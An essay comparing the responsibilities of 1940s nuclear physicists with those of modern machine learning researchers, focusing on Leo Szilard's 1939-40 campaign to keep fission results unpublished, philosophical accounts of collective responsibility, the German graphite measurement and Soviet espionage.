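# 1940s Nuclear Physics and Modern Machine Learning: How the Two Fields Differ and Which Ways of Taking Responsibility Could Carry Over

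## What is being compared, and why does it bear on responsibility?

Nuclear physics is the study of the atomic nucleus. Machine learning is the study of programs that derive their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Researchers in both fields have had to consider that their work might do harm on a very large scale. Physicists faced this possibility from early 1939, after the discovery of nuclear fission, and machine learning researchers have faced it more recently, as their systems grew more capable. A small group of physicists tried to keep their results secret, lost control of the work to the state, and then tried to influence what the state did with it. Writers on AI often cite this history to machine learning researchers, sometimes as a model and sometimes as a warning. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works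 that look for lessons about governing AI in nuclear history. Scholars still dispute whether the two technologies are similar enough for such lessons to hold.

Much of that literature concerns states and their use of treaties, inspection and deterrence. A narrower question is what the researchers could have done as a community, and what anyone can fairly blame them for not doing. The answer depends partly on the technology, but also on the researchers' relationships with one another and with whoever paid them.

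### The two technologies

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, usually after it absorbs a neutron, one of the uncharged particles found in nuclei. The nucleus breaks into roughly equal parts and releases energy, usually with two or more new neutrons, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary*. Those neutrons may split other nuclei, which release more neutrons. This chain reaction sustains itself if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down. Nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, which for the wartime physicists meant uranium-235 or plutonium, both of them scarce. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical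 and therefore very hard to separate. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so it has to be made from uranium-238 in a reactor.

Machine learning produces models. To train one, developers have it predict parts of a very large body of data, such as text, and adjust its internal numbers slightly so that the next prediction comes closer. After many rounds, these numbers, called weights, contain whatever the model has learned. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight. Training takes compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips. The most capable models take so much of it that only a few organisations can train them. These organisations are called frontier labs and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Running a model also takes compute, and increasingly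 so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to techniques that use more computing power on intermediate steps before a system gives its final answer.

### From discovery to law

The National Park Service, which keeps a chronology of the American bomb project, supplies most of the dates that matter here.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin. |
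| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter urging President Roosevelt to procure uranium and support fission research. The physicist Leo Szilard had drafted it. |
| 1942 | The United States commits itself to building a bomb and puts the Army in charge. |
| 6 August 1945 | A uranium bomb explodes over Hiroshima, killing and wounding tens of thousands. |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which transfers the programme from the Army to a civilian commission. |

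Two of these dates need explanation. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. The Park Service says Roosevelt received it the same day, but the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* dates its delivery to 11 October, when Europe was already at war. The United States also committed to the bomb in stages. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Officials had tentatively decided to go ahead by early 1942, and the Army took over that summer. Roosevelt did not approve the investment until 28 December 1942, and it grew to more than $2 billion, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

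These years contain two quite different situations for anyone asking what scientists could have done, although people often group them all under the name "Manhattan Project".

In 1939 physicists studied fission at universities, in what the American Institute of Physics describes as independently directed programmes with very little money. They shared news in conversation and in journals. Niels Bohr brought word of the discovery to New York on 16 January, and ten days later he and Enrico Fermi announced it at a physics conference in Washington. Groups in Washington, Berkeley and Paris soon began their own experiments, though nobody had assigned them the problem. By March three teams, one in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, had each measured enough neutrons per fission to make a chain reaction plausible. Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*,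 dates the first American government money for the work, $6,000, to February 1940. Szilard had estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000.

The project of 1942 to 1945 was a state enterprise that employed over 130,000 people. Both the project and its main sites, at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Hanford, were secret. According to the National Park Service, Truman learned that the project existed only on the day after Roosevelt's death made him president. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending at $1.8 billion in the last three years, compared with $15 million in the three years before. Most of the $15 million was presumably spent late in that period, since Smyth counts only about $300,000 in approved projects by November 1941. Authority had also moved away from the physicists. From the autumn of 1941, a group of six people, none of them a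 nuclear physicist, discussed general policy: the President, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Chief of Staff, Bush, and the chemist James Conant.

The boundary between the two situations is blurred. Through 1940 and 1941 American physicists worked under government contracts that were still small. In Europe the open period was shorter. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April 1939, and a secret project in the war office began immediately afterward. But the difference is large enough that any comparison that ignores it will be misleading. Machine learning today resembles both situations, since papers and open weights circulate freely while the frontier labs run expensive projects in private.

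### Blame without a culprit

Suppose a thousand researchers each publish a small, sensible improvement to some technique, and together the improvements make possible a disaster none of them wanted. Each paper was harmless alone, and withholding any one of them would have changed little. No individual is guilty, yet it seems odd to say that nobody is responsible. Philosophers discuss such cases as collective responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains as attaching blame to a group as distinct from its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Joel Feinberg's classification, which allows for a fault that belongs to the group and is not divided among its members.

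H. D. Lewis called the idea of collective responsibility barbarous in 1948, and R. S. Downie objected that collectives make no moral choices and so can have no moral faults. Defenders usually reply that some groups do choose. Peter French distinguished "conglomerates", such as companies and universities, which have decision procedures and outlast their members, from "aggregates", which are mere collections of people. A research field doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has journals, conferences and learned societies but no office that can decide for everyone. It is probably closest to what Larry May calls a "putative group", an aggregate with enough leadership and solidarity to give itself a structure if it tried.

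Much of the debate about whether such a group can be blamed for doing nothing goes back to a 1970 paper by Virginia Held. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) gives a version of her example in which a bully is beating a defenceless person in a subway car. The passengers are strangers to each other, and the bully is stronger than any one of them. Anyone who stepped in alone would be in danger, but two together could stop him. Nobody moves. It would be unfair to blame any single passenger for not fighting the bully, but Held considered the passengers responsible for failing to form a group that could act.

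Her verdict depends on the passengers being able to see and speak to one another. If each were locked in a separate compartment, the victim would suffer just as much, but the group would not be to blame. *A group can be blamed for failing to act together only if it was able to.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that others must also have had moral grounds to expect the group to act. It cites Violetta Igneski's view that the duty arises where members know, or should know, that they could prevent the harm.

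The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Held's conclusion puzzling. It holds that the responsibility falls entirely on the individuals, and that the emergency called for one person with the sense to take charge. Schmid describes a case that counts against this, in which one passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they look away. The group she belongs to has still failed, yet she has done nothing wrong. (Szilard, who spent early 1939 pressing colleagues to keep their fission results quiet, was in a somewhat similar position.) The case shows that blame need not fall on every member. It gives weaker support to the claim that any blame stays with the group alone, since Schmid himself ends by assigning it to the passenger who refused. Whether blame falls on scientists individually or as a group, joint action must have been possible.

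Sara Rachel Chant, whose example Schmid also discusses, imagines three people holding each other at gunpoint in a ring while a child dies of thirst nearby. Together they could save the child with the water in their flasks. Whoever lowers a gun risks being shot, so none of them is at fault for keeping it raised, and Chant concludes that the three are responsible as a collection although no one of them is. But it is doubtful that they are able to act together in a sense that supports blame, unless they have some way to lower their guns at the same moment and see the others do it. The members of a group must have a way to reach an agreement they can rely on, given their current situation. It is not enough that the harm would stop if everybody stopped. Rival laboratories and rival states can end up in the same position as the three people in the ring.

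Blame concerns past harms, but most of what people fear from machine learning has not happened. Philosophers also speak of forward-looking responsibility, which covers what a group can be expected to do about a harm, including preventing its return, whether or not the group is to blame. This responsibility also requires a group to be able to act together, and the requirement matters more in practice here because a group that cannot yet do so may still be able to develop the ability.

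By this standard, the physicists of 1939 were like passengers in one car, a group with no set procedure for making decisions together. By 1943 many of them worked inside an organisation that had a very effective procedure for making decisions, but they did not control it. They could still advise, protest or leave, but they had largely lost the power to stop the work collectively.

### Five features that decide whether a field can act

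Five features of a research field affect its members' ability to act together: how large it is, how open it is, who owns the work, what material it depends on, and whether its members share a sense of danger.

The most obvious difference is the size of the field. A few dozen people who know each other can settle something by letter and will notice if one of them breaks his word, but many thousands need an institution to speak for them. A larger field also has more capable groups that might refuse to cooperate, and a single refusal can be enough to defeat an effort to keep a result out of print.

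When researchers publish freely, they can see what others are doing, which helps them recognise a danger early and check whether colleagues are keeping a promise. But publishing also gives each result to people who made no such promise. In a secretive field, researchers can easily withhold a result, but they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same, which is the predicament of Chant's three gunmen.

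Who owns the research determines who is entitled to stop it. A professor with a small grant can choose not to publish a paper, whereas an employee of an army or a company generally needs permission either to withhold it or to publish it. But concentrated ownership can also strengthen the power to act. Companies and states are conglomerates in French's sense, and a handful of boards could in principle agree on something that ten thousand independent academics never would. Employers may gain the power that individual researchers lose, and much of the responsibility moves with it.

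A scarce material input makes restraint possible without everyone's consent, because whoever controls the supply can refuse to sell. It also makes cheating easier to detect. The physicists recognized the importance of supply early. According to the American Institute of Physics, when Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Einstein in July 1939, they wanted his help in getting Belgium to secure the uranium in its Congo colony. Machine learning also depends on a scarce input, the chips that supply compute, but unlike plutonium, its finished product is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

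Igneski's condition is that the members know what they could prevent, so it matters whether they share a sense of danger. People who disagree about whether there is a bully in the car will not organise against him, and Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy cite disagreement about the risks as one of the differences. Agreement was patchy among the physicists too. Smyth wrote that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications of their science that the first efforts, both to restrict publication and to win government support, came largely from a small foreign-born group around Szilard. A sense of danger settles little by itself, since this group's fear of a German bomb was a reason both to keep results quiet and to ask Roosevelt for uranium.

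## How did physicists try to keep fission secret, and what did it achieve?

Szilard began trying to restrict nuclear results in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of fission. He had left Germany for England after Hitler came to power, and in 1933 he had the idea that neutrons might sustain a chain reaction in some element. He filed a patent on the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning officials of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

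Historians disagree about why Szilard took out the patent. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), an article based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, sees it as an attempt at control, because a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard wanted attention. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown, and military and technical officials would have to look closely at such an application. Szilard hoped they would then pay for research, but they did not. *New report* (2015), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from AI, summarises a longer study by Grace. It leaves Szilard's aim open but concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the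 military's attention.

Officials had some excuse for ignoring Szilard. He knew of no reaction that behaved as the patent required, and he was looking for one in something like artificial radioactivity. Wellerstein told Grace that no experiment supported these speculations and that people at the time were perhaps right to see Szilard as a kind of crank.

In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists working on the dangerous questions in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share their results only with one another. He put this to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, and predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They considered his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting the patent for money.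 They also found secrecy alien to science. According to Weart, even those who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries believed that secrecy would pervert research as well as slow it.

Szilard had also lost faith, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission that month. Szilard heard about it from Wigner in January, and on the 26th he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal.

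### The approach to Joliot

A chain reaction now depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, and how many. Szilard expected Fermi at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot in Paris to investigate this question, and he wanted both of them to keep the answer from the Germans. He sent word to Fermi through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later thought that he and Fermi had both been trying to be conservative, Fermi by playing down an unproved danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

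Szilard turned to Joliot partly because of a misunderstanding. A secretary at Columbia had mistakenly opened a telegram for a visiting physicist, in which Joliot's colleague Hans Halban wrote that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard guessed that they concerned fission and that Joliot had decided to keep quiet for the time being. Weart finds that Joliot had probably not even begun such experiments when the two men last spoke, though he soon did. Szilard also knew that any secrecy on Joliot's part was the ordinary kind, in which a scientist holds back a result until he is ready to publish it.

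Szilard asked for very little in his letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939. He said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send in some weeks. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible, and that this might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, he wrote, but had reached no conclusion and would take Joliot's view seriously if he had one. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work and asking for help for a refugee scientist, but he did not mention secrecy.

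No cable came, so Joliot, Halban and their collaborator Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

### A vote and a cable

Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group then found them with a different apparatus. Their estimate of about two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*.

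A few days later Szilard and Fermi met Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, to decide whether to publish the papers. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

Then they heard of the French note. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had shown only that fission releases some neutrons. The number per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible, was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too, because otherwise he would be giving them his results without seeing theirs. Fermi was unconvinced but agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head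 of Columbia's physics department, who did not decide right away.

Szilard's friends acted without waiting for him. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban, whom he knew well, to ask whether Joliot would delay publication as the Americans had. Weisskopf also cabled P. M. S. Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to help, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In America the group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at Illinois and John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, also joined. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so he could put anyone working on fission neutrons in touch with the others. Bohr, then visiting the United States, doubted both that fission could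 cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could hide anything important from military experts. But he went along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without consulting him.

Under the arrangement set out in Weisskopf's cable, physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Physicists would wait longer for public credit, but the date a paper arrived would prove who had been first. They would also send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, so that participants could keep up with their rivals' work.

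The plan's terms did not protect participants if someone else published. Wigner told Dirac that the Americans were willing to cooperate but knew that their interests might suffer if scientists elsewhere went ahead. Holding back a paper was also a greater sacrifice for physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves than for established ones. When Szilard later described the plan to the government committee that Roosevelt had appointed in response to Einstein's letter, he suggested compensating these lesser-known physicists with an addition to their salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that younger men at Columbia had raised the objection with Szilard.

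### The French refusal

Joliot's team answered around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because on 24 February an American news agency, Science Service, had told the press about the Carnegie group's work. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie work was harmless and asked again whether they would delay. By 7 April he had Joliot's final answer, which was to publish.

The Science Service news story of 16 March wrongly described the new French result as a confirmation of a discovery by Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution. Roberts's group had seen neutrons emerge some seconds after fission. These come from the radioactivity of the fragments, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. Weart thinks it very likely that the Paris team had seen the story. If so, they had read that Americans had made their discovery first, and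 they had reason to think the secret was already leaking out in the United States, whose physicists were asking them to keep it.

The French team later recalled other reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. Weart suggests that they would have found it more plausible from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. If others published first, the French might have trouble raising money to develop industrial nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any weapon. They imagined that an atomic bomb would need many tons of natural uranium, and they were right that nobody would build one like that soon. Finally, papers passed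 privately among laboratories in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions.

Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April to explain himself. He said he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but others besides his team and the people Szilard had warned were working on the question, and newspapers were already describing what fission might mean for energy. He supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

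It is hard to call this unreasonable. Like Chant's gunmen, Joliot could not be sure that the others were holding back, even with a cable from Weisskopf. But the French overestimated the competition. They believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on fission neutrons, when according to Weart only the Columbia group was then doing a similar experiment. Joliot could have asked Fermi or Bohr how far the plan had got, and the plan would have protected the date of his paper while he waited for an answer.

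At Columbia, too, the decision to publish rested partly on poor information. Pegram, who made it, did not know how many people Szilard's friends had already won over to secrecy. Szilard later heard from Pegram that Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. Goldhaber knew them because Szilard had told him under a promise of secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. The French paper followed on 22 April and put the number of neutrons released per fission between three and four (the true value is about 2.5).

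Weart argues that the French paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and that it set off official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI goes further and blames Joliot's publication for several nuclear weapons programmes. The German dates are consistent with this, but they don't show that his paper alone was responsible. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) traces one German initiative to a colloquium on fission at Göttingen, after which the physicist Georg Joos felt obliged to write to the education ministry. The other began on 24 April, when Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office from Hamburg about very powerful explosives. By then the Columbia papers had been in print for more than a week. Joliot's refusal probably mattered more because it released everyone else from the agreement than because of the number he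 published.

### The second attempt

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, which achieved part of what Szilard wanted. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost as before.

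Szilard hoped the American government's committee would act, but it remained nearly idle. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, the most he could get was a suggestion from Admiral Harold Bowen that the physicists might censor themselves as they thought necessary.

Some physicists had begun to withhold their work. In February Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a reactor of uranium and carbon would behave, and asked it not to print the paper until further notice. His motives were mixed. By his own account he meant to tell the government that he would publish unless it asked him not to and took action itself, and Einstein sent a letter on his behalf that reached the White House. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

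Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs very few, which made graphite a promising moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Then Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that should itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret. His wording implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

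Until then, secrecy had depended on Szilard hearing of a paper and talking to its author. This method could not catch a dangerous paper if its authors saw no danger in it. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that they had made neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium in Turner's sequence. They had not connected their work with the fission problem.

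Scientists protested from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, had found a better place to intervene, the National Academy of Sciences, which he had recently joined. Around the beginning of June he spoke in favour of censorship at a meeting of its research council, which set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of a subcommittee for uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee mailed each paper round for comment, released it if it seemed harmless, and otherwise circulated it only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public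 spirit.

Within a few weeks this arrangement covered all American fission research. The government had no part in it, and the United States would not enter the war for another eighteen months.

The Breit committee kept most of the 1939 design, including the dated papers and the private circulation, but it worked through editors. Breit saw every competitor's papers, so an author no longer had to understand the danger or trust the others to keep their word. Breit also had the Academy's standing, whereas Szilard in 1939 had been a foreigner without a job. Breit needed the consent of only one country, since the British, French and German laboratories had already gone quiet. The war probably helped more than any of these advantages. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit while German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. He said he would have opposed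 such a procedure six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

The Berkeley group soon followed the new procedure. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent two letters to the *Physical Review* after discovering plutonium, and the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

The physicists did not run the system for long. Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy gradually moved from self-censorship by individuals to review by the journals, then to control by civilian officials, and by 1943 to control by the military. The people who built the early stages thought of them as temporary, and even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. As early as the spring of 1940, Szilard recalled, the chairman of the government's committee proposed leaving him and Fermi out of a meeting on uranium because the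 matter was secret.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

Weart believes that withholding the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. They could have corrected their mistake if the American value had been published. Reed also attributes the German choice to an experimental error.

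The experiment in question was by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, who in January 1941 built a sphere of graphite bricks from the firm Siemens and measured how far neutrons spread through it. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, the absorption cross section, which for carbon is a few millibarns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They obtained it from the formula

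$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $L$ is the distance the neutrons diffuse, $N$ the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and $\sigma_s$ the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus instead of entering it. Bothe and Jensen found $L$ to be 36 centimetres, which gave 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite, measured the absorption of the ash, and subtracted it, which left 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe judged that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. Anderson and Fermi had obtained 3.0 the previous April.

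Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, blamed Bothe after the war, and in 1967 he said that air between the bricks had spoiled the result. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, note that the historian Mark Walker had already shown that Heisenberg's claims should not be accepted uncritically. They reworked the experiment with a modern simulation and found that air cannot be the explanation, because even one per cent of it would have more than doubled the measured absorption. Like the Americans, the Germans used a scattering value that was too low, and this inflated their results by about a fifth. With the right value, the absorption is 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon and 7.7 for the Siemens graphite. The difference came almost entirely from impurities, mainly boron, at about seven atoms per million.

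Bothe missed the boron because he looked for it in the ash, and much of it escapes when graphite burns. Fermi ran into the same problem when he burned graphite that same month. Bothe's measurement was right for the graphite he could get, but not for pure carbon. The graphite the Americans used in their first reactor had a corrected absorption cross-section of 4.1 millibarns, little more than half that of Bothe's.

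The Germans also found out about the boron in graphite without Fermi's help, and Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the whole programme in February 1942, its experts acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because they thought nobody could practically make it purer. Park and colleagues think this judgement was rational. The best graphite starts from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. Coke from coal was so scarce that the shortage held back steel production. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but they solved the problem in 1942 because physicists learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and could give its processing the highest priority of any war order.

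Heisenberg had predicted Fermi's figure, 3 millibarns, from theory in 1939, but the Germans abandoned it after Bothe's experiment. A second measurement, by a Nobel laureate, might have led them to look for impurities a year before the army's review, when the programme still had the army's support. They would still have needed cleaner coke. Fermi's figure was also too low, probably because of errors in the experiment, and a repetition in 1942 gave 4.9. Weart's "conceivably" is still fair, but the evidence since he wrote makes it look much less likely that withholding the figure had an effect.

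Ord notes that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite would be and published their finding in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the same journal that was keeping Fermi's value out of print. Nobody who could have used the finding seems to have noticed it. A paper from Columbia would probably have attracted more attention, but the episode suggests that rivals were less likely to notice a published result than Szilard feared.

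Meanwhile, the secrecy did not help an ally that was making the same mistake about carbon. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Joliot's measurement of carbon was much too high because of impurities. His colleagues brought their preference for heavy water to England in 1940, and the British considered carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans told them otherwise.

### What the other papers were worth

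In 1940, physicists also had to decide whether to publish results other than the graphite value. Together, Weart and Ord allow a rough comparison of what the Americans did with each result and when their rivals had it.

| Result | What the Americans did | What rivals had |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor of uranium and carbon (Szilard, February 1940) | Szilard withheld it. | German and Soviet physicists had the general idea of a reactor, but not the best layout. |
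| Neutron absorption in carbon (Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | Fermi withheld it at Pegram's request. | Soviet physicists published on graphite in 1940. Bothe measured a German sample in January 1941. |
| Plutonium as a material for bombs (Turner, May 1940) | Turner withheld it at Szilard's request. | The Germans had the idea in July 1940. The Soviets got it in 1943, from spies. |
| Neptunium (McMillan and Abelson, June 1940) | They published it. | The Germans had isolated neptunium by May 1941. The Soviets used the American paper in 1943. |

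Withholding Turner's paper gained perhaps two months on Germany and nearly three years on the Soviet Union. The neptunium paper caused much alarm, but the countries that could have learned from it apparently didn't notice it. Soviet physicists turned to it only after their spies had told them about plutonium.

Szilard's own paper may have been the most valuable of the four. In July 1939 he had worked out that a reactor runs best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator. According to Ord, Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures, which need enriched uranium, and in 1940 they concluded that they could not build a reactor without it. They corrected this in 1943, again using information from spies. The Germans mostly experimented with layers of uranium and moderator. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came very close to a chain reaction, a few weeks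 before Allied troops arrived. A detailed paper on reactors in an American journal in early 1940 could have saved both groups years of work if they had read it.

The secrecy, then, probably slowed the German project a little. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion, crediting Szilard with keeping many sensitive results unpublished and judging that his efforts probably slowed the project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may not have made much difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI also says in its summary that most of the secrecy effort ended with Joliot's refusal, which understates the importance of the papers withheld in 1940 and the Breit committee. Wellerstein told Grace that he considered the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, mainly because it led to lasting institutions.

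### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

Ord, relying on the historian Richard Rhodes, reports that the censorship itself alerted Soviet scientists. They realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals. He dates this to 1940, which seems early, since Breit's committee started work only in the middle of that year. Breit had no obvious remedy, because he could not easily replace the withheld papers with harmless ones by the same people.

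Spies then filled in most of what the journals left out. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official with access to secret files, sent Moscow a summary of a British report on whether a bomb was feasible. In March 1943 a source who was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for weapons. Fuchs later worked at Los Alamos, and in October 1945 he supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in all. According to Ord, historians often estimate that this material saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Reed notes that the first Soviet reactor followed the design of one at Hanford.

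Nearly all of this happened after the state had taken over, with guards and security checks that Breit never had. Journal review could not have prevented it, because the project trusted the spies with its documents. Many of them acted from conviction, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money.

In August 1945 the American authorities published much of the science in Smyth's official account. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted a clear line between what its scientists could and could not discuss. Historians disagree about how much the book gave away. Ord thinks it did little for the Soviets except confirm what their spies had told them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who sides more with Groves's critics, who argued that even a general outline of the American programme would save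 a rival time.

The censors exposed one detail by trying to remove it. The first version of the book contained a sentence they had meant to leave out, about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. They cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed it was missing.

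## How much smaller and closer was the physics community?

Szilard could run a secrecy campaign by letter and cable because he had few people to write to. The American Physical Society had some 1,800 members in 1926, according to Weart in the society's *Afterword* (1976). The American Institute of Physics counted about 4,000 members in 1932 across its five member societies, which included the Physical Society. By 1951 the Physical Society alone had nearly 10,000, but much of that growth came after the war. White, in *American Physicists in the Current Quarter Century*, attributes it to physicists' wartime achievements. The society therefore probably had a few thousand members in 1939. In a 1951 survey that White cites, only 15 per cent of physicists named nuclear physics as their speciality, even though the bomb had made the field famous by then. If the share was no higher in 1939, the United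 States had a few hundred nuclear physicists at most.

Only a few laboratories took up the first fission experiments. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, names six that confirmed fission early in 1939 by detecting the energetic fragments, in Copenhagen, New York, Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris. To join in, a laboratory needed an active group, suitable apparatus and some existing interest in similar reactions. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news directly from Robert Oppenheimer, who taught there part of the year, but they were busy with light elements and did not follow it up. According to Weart, Americans published almost twice as many fission papers in 1939 as physicists in any other country.

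The number was small partly because few people were interested yet, and it could grow quickly. Luis Alvarez and a colleague at Berkeley used equipment they already had to see fission fragments within a day of reading about fission in a newspaper.

### Friends, relatives and one editor

The first news of fission passed between people who knew each other well. Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. At Christmas she showed the letter to her nephew, Otto Frisch, and they worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Frisch worked at Bohr's institute and told him on 3 January. Bohr sailed for America four days later. He wanted to say nothing until Frisch and Meitner had published, so that nobody else could claim the credit, but the news slipped out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January.

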